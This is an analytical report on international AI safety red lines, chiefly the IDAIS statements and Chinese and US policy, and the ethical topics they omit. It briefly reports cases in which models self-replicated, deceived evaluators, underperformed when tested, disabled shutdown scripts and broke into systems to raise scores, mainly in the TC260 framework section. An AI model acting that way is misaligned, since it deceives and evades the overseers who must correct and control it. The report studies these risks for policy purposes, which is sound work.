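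The Beijing deadline was about the risk of crossing a line, which can happen long before people lose control. The deadline can therefore have passed even though the contributors judge current systems incapable of causing a full loss of control. For replication, it had passed by the end of 2024, when the Fudan group reported that open models could copy themselves.

Part of the delay is scientific. The contributors concede that current tests cannot rule out a harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a model might behave. Casper and Mindermann also note that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after models crossed earlier thresholds. Better science would not prevent this, because a company can change a threshold just as easily when it is well measured.

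### Research that rivals could share

The Singapore Consensus argues that competitors can cooperate on some safety research, which it calls an area of mutual interest. In the 2026 version, this means research and information that developers can work on together with little risk to themselves. The main example is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information and standards because an accident can make passengers nervous about flying in general. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers and countries to share reports of serious AI incidents in the same way.

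The Singapore Consensus took the idea from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Bengio and Mindermann worked on both texts. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the main dangers of cooperating are that joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw in shared software. They found that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable subjects for cooperation.

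The Singapore contributors cite that paper but add risk evaluations to the list, which is more optimistic than the paper's findings. Bucknall and colleagues warn that some evaluations, such as those for chemical and nuclear weapons, involve sensitive national security information. Tegmark and colleagues partly agree, noting that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

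Bucknall and colleagues think a state could share techniques that reliably stop AI from copying or improving itself without approval, provided the techniques reduce the risk worldwide and reveal nothing sensitive. Sharing them would help because a model that copies itself out of a data centre in California could end up on servers in Shanghai. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

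Some details of replication tests are risky to share. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that its best model can copy itself to another machine, and wants to warn an American competitor. It could safely share the result and its definition of a successful copy. If it also shared the software that helped the agent plan, the competitor might use it to build better agents. Explaining which security measures had failed would show the competitor how to break into similar systems.

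Aviation also differs because publishing a safety test for aircraft doesn't help a plane pass it. A published replication test may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise it. The laboratories might therefore have to keep the exact tasks secret even if they trusted each other completely.

These drawbacks do not rule out sharing, as the Fudan group and UK AISI have both published accounts of their replication tests. But rivals would find it easiest to share definitions, results and incident reports, and hardest to share the full test set-up, which another laboratory would need to check the result.

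## Which ethical questions do the statements leave out?

The scientists left out most of what people usually mean by AI ethics. The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention censorship, discrimination, human rights, jobs, autonomous weapons or the moral status of AI, which is the question of whether an AI system could matter for its own sake, as an animal that feels pain does. The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement doesn't mention these subjects either.

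In the table below, "mentioned" means the signatories used at least a phrase about the topic, and "treated" means they also proposed a way to deal with it.

| Topic | Ditchley, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 (organisers' summary) | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and privacy | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
| Censorship | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
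| Discrimination | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human rights | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Jobs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Autonomous weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sharing of benefits | Mentioned | Treated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Moral status of AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
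| Whose values AI should follow | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |

Of the 50 cells, 43 are marked "Absent", and a stricter marker would have included more. Venice is marked for privacy because its signatories wanted "privacy-preserving" ways to verify what developers claim (IDAIS), though these would mainly protect the secrets of companies and states. Ditchley is marked for concentration of power because its signatories warned that AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions" (IDAIS, 2023). They did not discuss who would hold the power afterwards.

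The Beijing line on power-seeking doesn't count here, since it limits the power of AI systems and leaves their owners alone.

### Harms that cross no red line

An AI system can do a lot of harm without crossing any of the Beijing red lines. Suppose a city's police use one to recognise faces and follow members of a religious minority from camera to camera. The system doesn't copy itself or gain power of its own, and it isn't used for weapons or hacking. It doesn't deceive its regulator, who may well have ordered the surveillance. A bank's model that rejects loan applications from women more often than from men with the same income crosses no line either. A drone that selects and kills a soldier without human approval doesn't cross one either, because the weapons line covers only weapons of mass destruction and violations of the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

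The red line on deception covers only AI systems that mislead their designers or regulators about the other four red lines. It doesn't cover a chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned book, even if a reader therefore never learns that the book exists.

In each of these cases the system does what the people in charge want, so nobody has lost control of it. The police case would still count as misuse, but the London signatories limited their statement to non-state actors, so it doesn't cover a government that uses AI against its own citizens.

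They also reversed the usual worry about concentrated power. The text that Tsinghua AIR published warns that abilities "previously concentrated in states" are reaching criminals and lone individuals. That fear is reasonable for pathogens, but people who have lived under a secret police might be less reassured by governments keeping the strongest hacking tools.

The omission of moral status also matters in practice. The Ditchley signatories wanted operators to shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with every copy of it. If such a system could suffer or had interests of its own, deleting thousands of copies would need a justification beyond convenience. Most of the signatories may think this possibility too remote to mention, and nearly every other international text on AI also omits it.

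### What the signatories did include

Sharing the benefits of AI is the only topic in the table for which an IDAIS group proposed institutions. The Beijing signatories wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading "while ensuring broad access to the benefits of AI technologies". Multilateral institutions would enforce the red lines and see that "benefits are shared broadly". The bargain resembles the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons keep their right to civilian nuclear power. But "broad access" could mean only that a country's citizens can all use a foreign chatbot, or that the country also has data centres and a share of the profits.

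The word "ethical" appears once in the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements, when the Venice group suggests that states help institute "ethical norms for AI engineering". The group's example is engineers' duty to protect the public, which would not settle how an AI system should behave. States would also write the duty, and few governments would define the public interest in a way that lets engineers refuse the government's own orders. An engineer in Shenzhen whose client is the police might therefore get little help from the duty.

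The London statement treats privacy as a condition on measures against misuse. Besides identity checks, the signatories wanted developers to keep investing in monitoring for misuse, and they welcomed cooperation between developers and law enforcement, including Interpol. These measures all involve collecting more information about users, and the signatories asked for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout".

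The protection that clause offers depends on what "appropriate" means. Suppose an activist asks a model to help her get around a national firewall. One government would consider this hacking, while another would consider it ordinary access to news. Identity checks would give the developer her name, and the privacy safeguards would determine whether the police also get it. The signatories didn't describe the safeguards or say who should decide whether a user is malicious.

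The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers more kinds of harm. Casper and Mindermann report that chatbots have been involved in suicides and sometimes encouraged vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. Their note for policymakers has separate headings for child safety and mental health. On child safety, the contributors want shared filters that remove sexual abuse material from training data, and reliable ways to stop models from producing fake nude images of real people. They consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. On mental health, they want developers to test for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and to release products gradually while measuring the effects, as in a clinical trial.

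These are ethical questions, though governments rarely disagree about them in public. One of the note's proposals raises a question that the contributors leave aside. They want monitoring during use to identify people who may be vulnerable, which means that software would read private conversations and guess at the user's state of mind. A frightened teenager might be glad of that, but she might also stop confiding in the chatbot if she knew, or worry about who else would see the result.

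The technical scope also leaves out the effect of AI agents on jobs. The note's section on agents in the economy covers reliability and security, because businesses hesitate to adopt agents that make mistakes. It doesn't discuss what happens to staff once agents become reliable. That is a policy question, and the report excludes research on policy.

### Three adjectives for values

Whose values an AI system should follow is the omitted question closest to the core of the signatories' own field. Alignment is hard to define without mentioning values or intentions. The Ditchley group wrote of "appropriate" norms and values. According to the IDAIS organisers' summary, the Shanghai meeting called for systems aligned with "human intentions and values". Casper and Mindermann define alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and add that current work tends to focus on behaviour.

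These adjectives would lead to different results if anyone relied on them. Suppose a young woman asks an assistant whether she should obey her parents and break off an engagement. If the assistant follows *intended* values, its answer depends on what the developer wanted. If it follows *appropriate* values, someone, perhaps a regulator, has to decide what is appropriate. *Human* values give the least guidance, because people who love their daughters have disagreed about this question for several thousand years.

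A similar choice is implicit in the Singapore report's definition of validation, which means checking that developers built the right system, one that meets "the needs of the user, developer, or society". The definition works well when those needs coincide, but it gives no guidance about an app that users enjoy and that makes its developer money but leaves a town worse informed.

A technical glossary only has to tell engineers how the report uses its terms, so none of this is a mistake. But the use of the word "values" in these texts is not evidence that the contributors agreed on any values.

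### Joint texts that do cover ethics

Chinese and Western governments have both backed texts that name several of the subjects the statements leave out, so the words "human rights" do not by themselves prevent a Chinese signature.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the organisation's 193 member states adopted in November 2021, goes furthest. It refers to human rights and fundamental freedoms throughout and has policy chapters on gender, work, the environment and culture. The member states, including China, agreed that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The United States had left UNESCO and did not rejoin until 2023, so the Western support came from European countries and others.

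That sentence is an ethical red line, and governments adopted it more than two years before the scientists met in Beijing. It is weaker than it sounds, because the Recommendation isn't binding and a government that runs a large network of cameras can maintain that watching for criminals isn't mass surveillance. The member states came closer than most to the subject of moral status when they recommended that AI systems should not have legal personality. But this was meant to keep people and companies answerable for what their systems do, and it doesn't settle whether a system could have interests.

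The scientists published the Ditchley statement on 31 October 2023. The next day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union announced the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit (UK government, 2023). Much of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* deals with the same dangers as the Ditchley statement, including misuse and loss of control. But the governments also recognised a need to address "the protection of human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability", along with bias, privacy and data protection.

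The governments did little more than list these subjects. By the standard of the table above, human rights would count as "mentioned" at Bletchley. The comparison still matters, because a mention takes only a few words and the Ditchley group had space to mention misinformation and data centres.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the text most similar to the IDAIS statements, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its list of dangers begins with engineered pandemics and ends with "mass unemployment, and systematic human rights violations". Bengio and Russell had signed every earlier IDAIS statement, and both were willing to publicly support this text, which named jobs and human rights. But the call is only four paragraphs long and sets no red lines itself, so its supporters did not have to decide which human rights violations an AI system must never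 commit.

A follow-up meeting in London in December 2025 gives some idea of how hard that would be. The Future Society, a non-profit that helped launch the call, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries to discuss where the lines should go. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their suggestions into seven areas. Four of them are similar to the IDAIS red lines: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and control of critical infrastructure. The other three are manipulation and children's safety, autonomous weapons, and human rights and justice.

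The participants were also concerned about a form of censorship in which AI systems leave out information for certain users and so narrow what people can discuss. One of their proposed red lines would keep a system off the market if it could change beliefs or create romantic attachments on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large share of its users.

The participants soon disagreed. Some could not settle what would count as "material" manipulation or how anyone would prove that a system had caused a particular psychological harm. Some wanted strict bans to protect children, while others replied that broad bans could violate children's own right to free expression. The Future Society notes that the proposals "do not represent full consensus". The participants also disputed where to put the thresholds for loss of control, so the disagreements were not limited to ethical subjects.

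The most direct challenge to the IDAIS approach came on 27 March 2026, when a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of state issued a declaration, published by The Elders, an organisation of former leaders. They wrote that AI systems were already fuelling mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties, and called for a wider definition of AI safety that would include social, political and economic effects. Three weeks later, the signatories at the London dialogue chose a narrower subject than any previous IDAIS group.

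### What China's official texts cover

The Chinese government has published far more about AI ethics than the joint scientific statements contain. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* appeared in October 2023, the same month as the Ditchley statement. It includes the principle "ethics first" (*lunli xianxing*, 伦理先行) and asks countries to prevent bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. It also says developers should protect personal privacy and keep AI under human control. The initiative asks all countries, especially large ones, to be prudent and responsible in military uses of AI, but it does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

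The wording on rights differs from UNESCO's. The Chinese text calls for respect for *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), the "rights and interests" of humanity, and does not use *renquan* (人权), the usual term for human rights. Chinese speakers use *quanyi* for the entitlements of consumers or workers, which the law grants and can adjust. *Renquan*, at least in the international treaties, refers to claims that a person can make against the state.

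The privacy principle has a similar limit. It opposes stealing, leaking and otherwise *illegally* collecting personal information, so a police database that national law authorises would not violate it.

Sovereignty gets much more attention than either. Under the initiative, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. Under this principle, an American chatbot in China would follow Chinese rules on speech, and a Chinese chatbot in Germany would follow German rules on privacy. The principle also leaves each government to decide what it does to public opinion at home.

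The initiative also answers a question the scientists left open, which is whose values AI should follow. It calls for AI development to conform to the "common values of humanity", namely peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Few people would object to these values, but people disagree about how they apply in specific cases, such as whether a particular election was democratic.

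The chair's statement from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference also covers jobs, calling for governments to assess how AI changes employment, offer training, and "effectively safeguard worker's rights and dignity". It criticizes an "unfair distribution of power", meaning power among countries, since the remedy is to help poorer ones benefit from AI. Like the 2023 initiative, it does not contain the phrase "human rights". The omission was a choice of some kind, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres had used the phrase at the same event. According to the UN, he said "Human rights must be protected" and added that people must keep control of every life-and-death decision.

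The main passages compare as follows, with the 2023 Chinese initiative in translation.

| Text | On rights | On surveillance and privacy | On sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Human rights and fundamental freedoms throughout | No AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" | States may regulate data within their territory, in line with international law |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "the protection of human rights" | Privacy and data protection, in a list | National approaches may differ |
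| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | "rights and interests" of humanity | Personal privacy; no illegal collection of data | Respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws |
| Global Call, 2025 | "systematic human rights violations" | Absent | Absent |
| Chair's statement, 2026 | "worker's rights and dignity" | "protection of personal information" | Respect differences in "social systems" |

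Neither Chinese text mentions a state's surveillance of its own people. The Global Call doesn't mention surveillance either, although it could fall under human rights violations.

### Where safety ends in Chinese

So far this comparison has relied on an English distinction between safety and ethics. Chinese speakers draw that distinction differently, partly because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, safety usually concerns accidents and security concerns enemies, so a seat belt is a safety measure and a door lock is a security measure. In Chinese, both are for *anquan*.

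English-speaking biologists, for example, distinguish biosafety, which keeps germs from escaping a laboratory by accident, from biosecurity, which keeps people from stealing or misusing them. The English version of the London statement refers to both, but the official Chinese translation uses *shengwu anquan* (生物安全) for each. It also uses *anquan* for AI safety, national security, cybersecurity and "memory-safe" programming languages. This overlap can hide a change of policy. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal more attention to crime and national security, but a Chinese translator could have kept the same Chinese name.

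Translators working from Chinese into English can choose "safety" or "security" for *anquan*, but sometimes they use both. In July 2025 Chinese companies and research institutes presented a set of voluntary promises whose title contains *anquan* once. The bilingual text that Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reproduced translates it as "Security and Safety". The promises cover both, since according to Concordia AI the companies agreed to test their models for dangers and to protect data and infrastructure, tasks that an English-speaking company would probably assign to two different departments.

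In its broader sense, "safety" includes some ethical subjects that the scientists left out of their safety statements. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), an official text unconnected to the scientists' Shanghai statement, has a section headed "Maintaining AI safety". The section begins by attaching great importance to safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection". It also covers hacking, terrorism, disinformation, the manipulation of public opinion and the need for ethical guidelines.

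The statements also leave out political content. In 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards listed 31 *anquan* (safety or security) risks in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service. The first group consists of content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state or material that harms the country's image. The second group is discrimination. Developers had to prepare at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. They also needed 500 questions about subjects such as Chinese history and culture that the model should normally answer, so that it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

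An American civil liberties organization would welcome the rules on discrimination but call much of the first group of rules censorship. For the Chinese developer, both are safety requirements.

This affects even the technical demands in the scientists' statements. The Beijing signatories wanted one-third of research spending to go to safety. A Chinese company that uses "safety" in its domestic sense could count the team that trains its chatbot to avoid forbidden political subjects, and might get some way towards one-third without doing any work on deception or replication. The signatories surely did not intend this, but their statement doesn't rule it out because it never defines safety spending.

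"Human control" may also have a wider meaning. Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control of AI at the 2026 conference, apparently for the first time. A contributor to *Forum* (2026), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, cautions that it isn't clear whether China's leaders share the alignment worries of the international safety community. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. For example, doctors at a hospital might be able to switch off a diagnostic system whenever they like, but have relied on its answers for so long that they could no longer diagnose a patient without it. They would still have control of the system under the usual technical definition, but may already have lost it under the broader one.

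## Does the omission show that safety can be agreed without agreeing on ethics?

The scientists agreed on five red lines while leaving most ethical questions out of their statements. This looks like evidence for separability, the claim that people can agree on preventing an AI catastrophe, and act on it, without settling their ethical and political differences. The argument for separability has three premises:

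1. The signatories differ deeply in ethics and politics.
2. They endorse the same red lines.
3. People can state and apply those red lines without settling their differences.

Agreement on these red lines doesn't require agreement on ethics if the signatories endorse the same lines, hold deeply different ethical views, and can apply the lines without choosing between those views. Few people would dispute the first condition, since the signatories put their names on the Beijing statement. It is less certain that their views differ as deeply as their nationalities suggest, or that anyone could apply the lines without taking sides. Signatories may also find later that they can't enforce the lines together, so the argument may hold only for drafting them.

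### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained such agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges on one court often reach the same verdict for different reasons, and they can avoid a quarrel by leaving the deeper reasons out of the judgment. Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people accept a particular rule but disagree about the reasons for it. A Catholic, a Confucian and a utilitarian could all accept a rule that no AI system may help anyone make smallpox. The Catholic might appeal to the sanctity of life, the Confucian to a ruler's duty to protect the people, and the utilitarian to the number of deaths.

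Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but many disagree about abortion. The Beijing list contains both kinds of agreement. Its line on weapons is close to a particular rule, while its line on power-seeking is more like a general principle. A Chinese official and an American civil liberties lawyer could both sign the line on power-seeking and then disagree about almost every case involving a government.

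In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which each side supports the shared rules for moral reasons of its own and so keeps to them when the balance of power changes. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while breaking it would do that side too much harm. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe had a truce of this sort, since each would have imposed its faith if it had been strong enough. Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy, so his idea has to be extended to cover two rival states, but the test is still whether each country would keep the red lines if it pulled far ahead of the other.

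Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and researchers who worry about the long-term dangers of more capable AI to work together on selected policies that served both groups. Each group could keep its own view about which problem mattered more. IDAIS faced a harder case, because Western governments could cut off China's supply of computer chips.

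*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) argues that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other comes from misunderstandings rather than real disagreements about values. It adds that where such disagreements remain, countries don't need common standards for every use of AI, and they can sometimes agree on a practical matter while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Zeng Yi, a co-author, later signed IDAIS statements. However, the paper is as hopeful about cooperation on ethics as on safety, so it gives no reason to avoid ethics.

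### Do the signatories represent different traditions?

An agreement across a divide is impressive only if the people who made it come from different sides of it. If French and Indian vegetarians agree on a menu without meat, this shows little about whether France and India could agree on a menu, because the vegetarians already agreed about meat.

Many of the Chinese signatories have a lot in common with their Western colleagues. Andrew Yao earned doctorates at Harvard and the University of Illinois, and taught at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua. Ya-Qin Zhang earned his doctorate at George Washington University and spent years at Microsoft. Xue Lan has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Chinese experts joined the international discussion of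 catastrophic risk through joint letters, summits and reports, then brought its ideas back to China. Yao's warning at a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing would have been familiar to Western researchers who study AI risk.

The signatories may therefore have agreed on the red lines simply because they had read the same papers and attended the same meetings. They may have disagreed little about the dangers of AI to begin with.

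The Chinese state's motives make the signatures harder to interpret. Singer and colleagues think the government backed these experts' new safety association mainly to take part in international discussions, which it could want to do without sharing the experts' fears.

This objection weakens the premise that the signatories differ deeply, but doesn't refute it. Two people can learn the same computer science and still disagree about censorship, and some of the signatories were not scientists. Fu Ying spent her career representing the Chinese government abroad, while Mary Robinson was the UN official responsible for criticising governments over human rights. The Chinese academics also work in a system where, as Singer and colleagues note, the heads of universities are usually Communist Party officials, who keep research in line with national aims. The signatures are therefore some evidence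 that the Chinese government could tolerate the red lines, but poor evidence of what most people in China believe.

### Can anyone word the lines without taking sides?

Every red line in the Beijing statement contains a word or phrase that needs interpreting, but only some of the interpretations depend on politics. The judgements in this table about which ones do are this report's reading of the text, since the signatories did not discuss the question.

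| Red line | What someone has to decide | How far the answer depends on political values |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | How much human help counts as assistance | Very little |
| Power-seeking | Who may give an AI system power, and how much | Heavily |
| Weapons | How much help is substantial | Little, because treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | How much loss is serious, and whether a government's own attacks count | Partly |
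| Deception | How often a system has to mislead its testers | Very little |

Words such as "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" are vague, but people can make them precise by choosing a number, as they do with speed limits. Choosing the number involves a value judgement about how much risk to accept. A government eager for economic growth might allow a model that copies itself in one test out of ten, while a more cautious one would allow no more than one in a hundred. They could still bargain and agree on a rate in between.

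Two governments can't compromise on the power-seeking red line the way they could settle on a figure between 1% and 10%, because the meaning of "unduly" depends on who holds power legitimately. If they disagree over whether a ruling party may put an AI system in charge of the courts, for example, there is no midpoint to settle on.

They could avoid the question by letting each country decide which increases in power are due within its own borders. The chair's statement from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference suggests this approach. It calls for AI to remain under human control everywhere, for AI agents to have "clearly defined decision-making authority", and for countries to respect one another's social systems. It doesn't specify who would define an agent's authority, so presumably each government would.

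Rivals could easily sign a power-seeking line of this kind. It would still apply to an agent that took control of a power station against the government's wishes, the case that most worries researchers who study loss of control. But a government using a system it had approved could never cross the line, however badly it treated its citizens. Rivals could agree on the rule without agreeing on ethics because its drafters had removed the ethical part.

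Even this rule would be hard to apply across borders. Suppose China has authorised a Shenzhen company's AI agent to manage shipping, and the agent gradually takes over the booking systems of ports in Peru, which hasn't authorised it. The two countries would need to agree on whose permission counts, but this is a familiar problem of jurisdiction that they could solve without a shared theory of justice.

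### What China has adopted

Governments are a better test than scientists because the Chinese and US governments clearly differ in ethics and politics. China has gone further than the United States in official language. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published an AI safety framework every year since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

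The first edition appeared six months after the Beijing meeting. It stated that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. The statements on replication and power-seeking closely resemble the Beijing lines, but this doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the committee, since both ideas were common in the research literature by then.

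TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) treats several of these dangers as things models have begun to do. It warns that a model may deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities, refuse instructions, or take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke into real systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether it outruns their ability to predict and control it.

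"Without authorisation" is easier to apply than "unduly", but it leaves the question of legitimate power to whoever grants the permission.

The framework's section on preventing loss of control follows a speech that Xi Jinping gave to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control. The standards committee, TC260, repeated this list almost word for word two months later. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superhuman AI. MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection is favourable, but in this case the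 committee clearly followed up on Xi's words.

China has still adopted weaker measures than the scientists asked for. The Beijing signatories wrote that no AI system should be able to copy itself or deceive its regulators. TC260's framework classes such behaviour as a risk and recommends ways to reduce it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained on the television programme News 1+1 that the framework isn't mandatory, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. The framework also describes innovation and development as the first priority.

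Other Chinese guidance is more specific about agents. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August an official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. If that law made the framework's warnings binding, China would be much closer to enforcing something like the red lines.

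The Chinese framework is awkward evidence that people can agree on safety without agreeing on ethics, because it treats the two together. It lists deceiving evaluators within a page or so of discrimination, illegal output and training data that distorts a model's values. It even includes people's emotional dependence on robots. An American reader could accept the entry on deception and reject the one on illegal output, so partial agreement remains possible. But the framework's writers evidently felt no need to set ethics aside before addressing loss of control.

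### What laboratories and companies have adopted

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to adopting the red lines as the scientists intended them. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI covers dangers on the Beijing list, as well as persuasion and collusion among AI systems. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. The laboratory can apply the limits to its own models and publish test results for other developers' models, but it can't make a company withdraw a product.

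Chinese companies have made vaguer promises. Five more firms joined the voluntary safety commitments in July 2025, bringing the total to 22. The revised text commits them to preventing risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI points out that it doesn't define those risks. A company could therefore keep the promise without testing whether its models can copy themselves.

Western developers have published much more detailed policies. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates but none from China. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) names a published framework for each of the five Western ones, but the institute found none for DeepSeek, Z.ai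 or Alibaba Cloud. Two leaders of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, have signed IDAIS statements, but the company had evidently not published a policy of its own by November 2025.

There have been signs of change since then. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

A published policy can also fall well short of the Beijing lines. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI's threshold for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an independent review, concludes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

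This pattern doesn't fit a clash between Chinese and Western ethics. Some American companies adopted weak thresholds, and some Chinese companies published none. Yet a Chinese state-backed laboratory wrote limits that Western safety researchers would find familiar.

### The American position in late 2026

The US government has agreed to talk about AI risks with China but hasn't adopted the red lines. When Xi visited Washington in September, the governments confirmed the dialogue that the two presidents had agreed on in May, and added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not use the same name for either. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a term Donald Trump prefers, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This is a small example of what Sunstein had in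 mind, since the two sides could set up talks without agreeing on what to call their subject. The difference could cause confusion later if an official has to decide whether an incident involving a chatbot counts as a superintelligence incident.

Trump said he would leave domestic regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). During the same visit, Xi asked that AI remain under human control.

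Progress in the autumn was slow. On 10 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said officials had discussed safeguards at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Nine days later, in Shenzhen, the presidents agreed to establish what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". They also discussed superintelligence, though Trump said they had not discussed how to define it.

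In the clearest result from Shenzhen, the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. An officer who clicks "approve" on a list of targets takes part in the decision only minimally, much as someone who approves a training run only minimally assists with it.

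Still, the IDAIS statements leave out autonomous weapons. The two governments have agreed on a sentence about that subject, but they have yet to announce a ban on self-replication, which the scientists agreed on in 2024. It would be odd if ethical disagreement had prevented the ban but not the sentence on weapons.

### Did adoption stall over values?

Public accounts suggest that disagreements about values are not why the two governments haven't adopted the red lines. If they were, there should be some trace of the argument, such as negotiators failing to agree on a clause about surveillance, or one side refusing to discuss replication until the other dealt with human rights. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the leaders apparently didn't raise surveillance and privacy in any substantive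 way when they met in May. An issue that nobody raised can't have blocked a deal, unless officials had already dropped more ambitious plans because they expected a quarrel.

The evidence for rivalry is much stronger. Bessent said that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", as quoted in ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture*. The United States tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on chips.

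Chinese officials distrust American motives just as much. TC260 included export controls in its list of AI safety risks, complaining that certain countries use them to block the supply of chips and software. In September China's minister of state security said Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model could threaten the country's critical infrastructure. When Anthropic called for slower AI development, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

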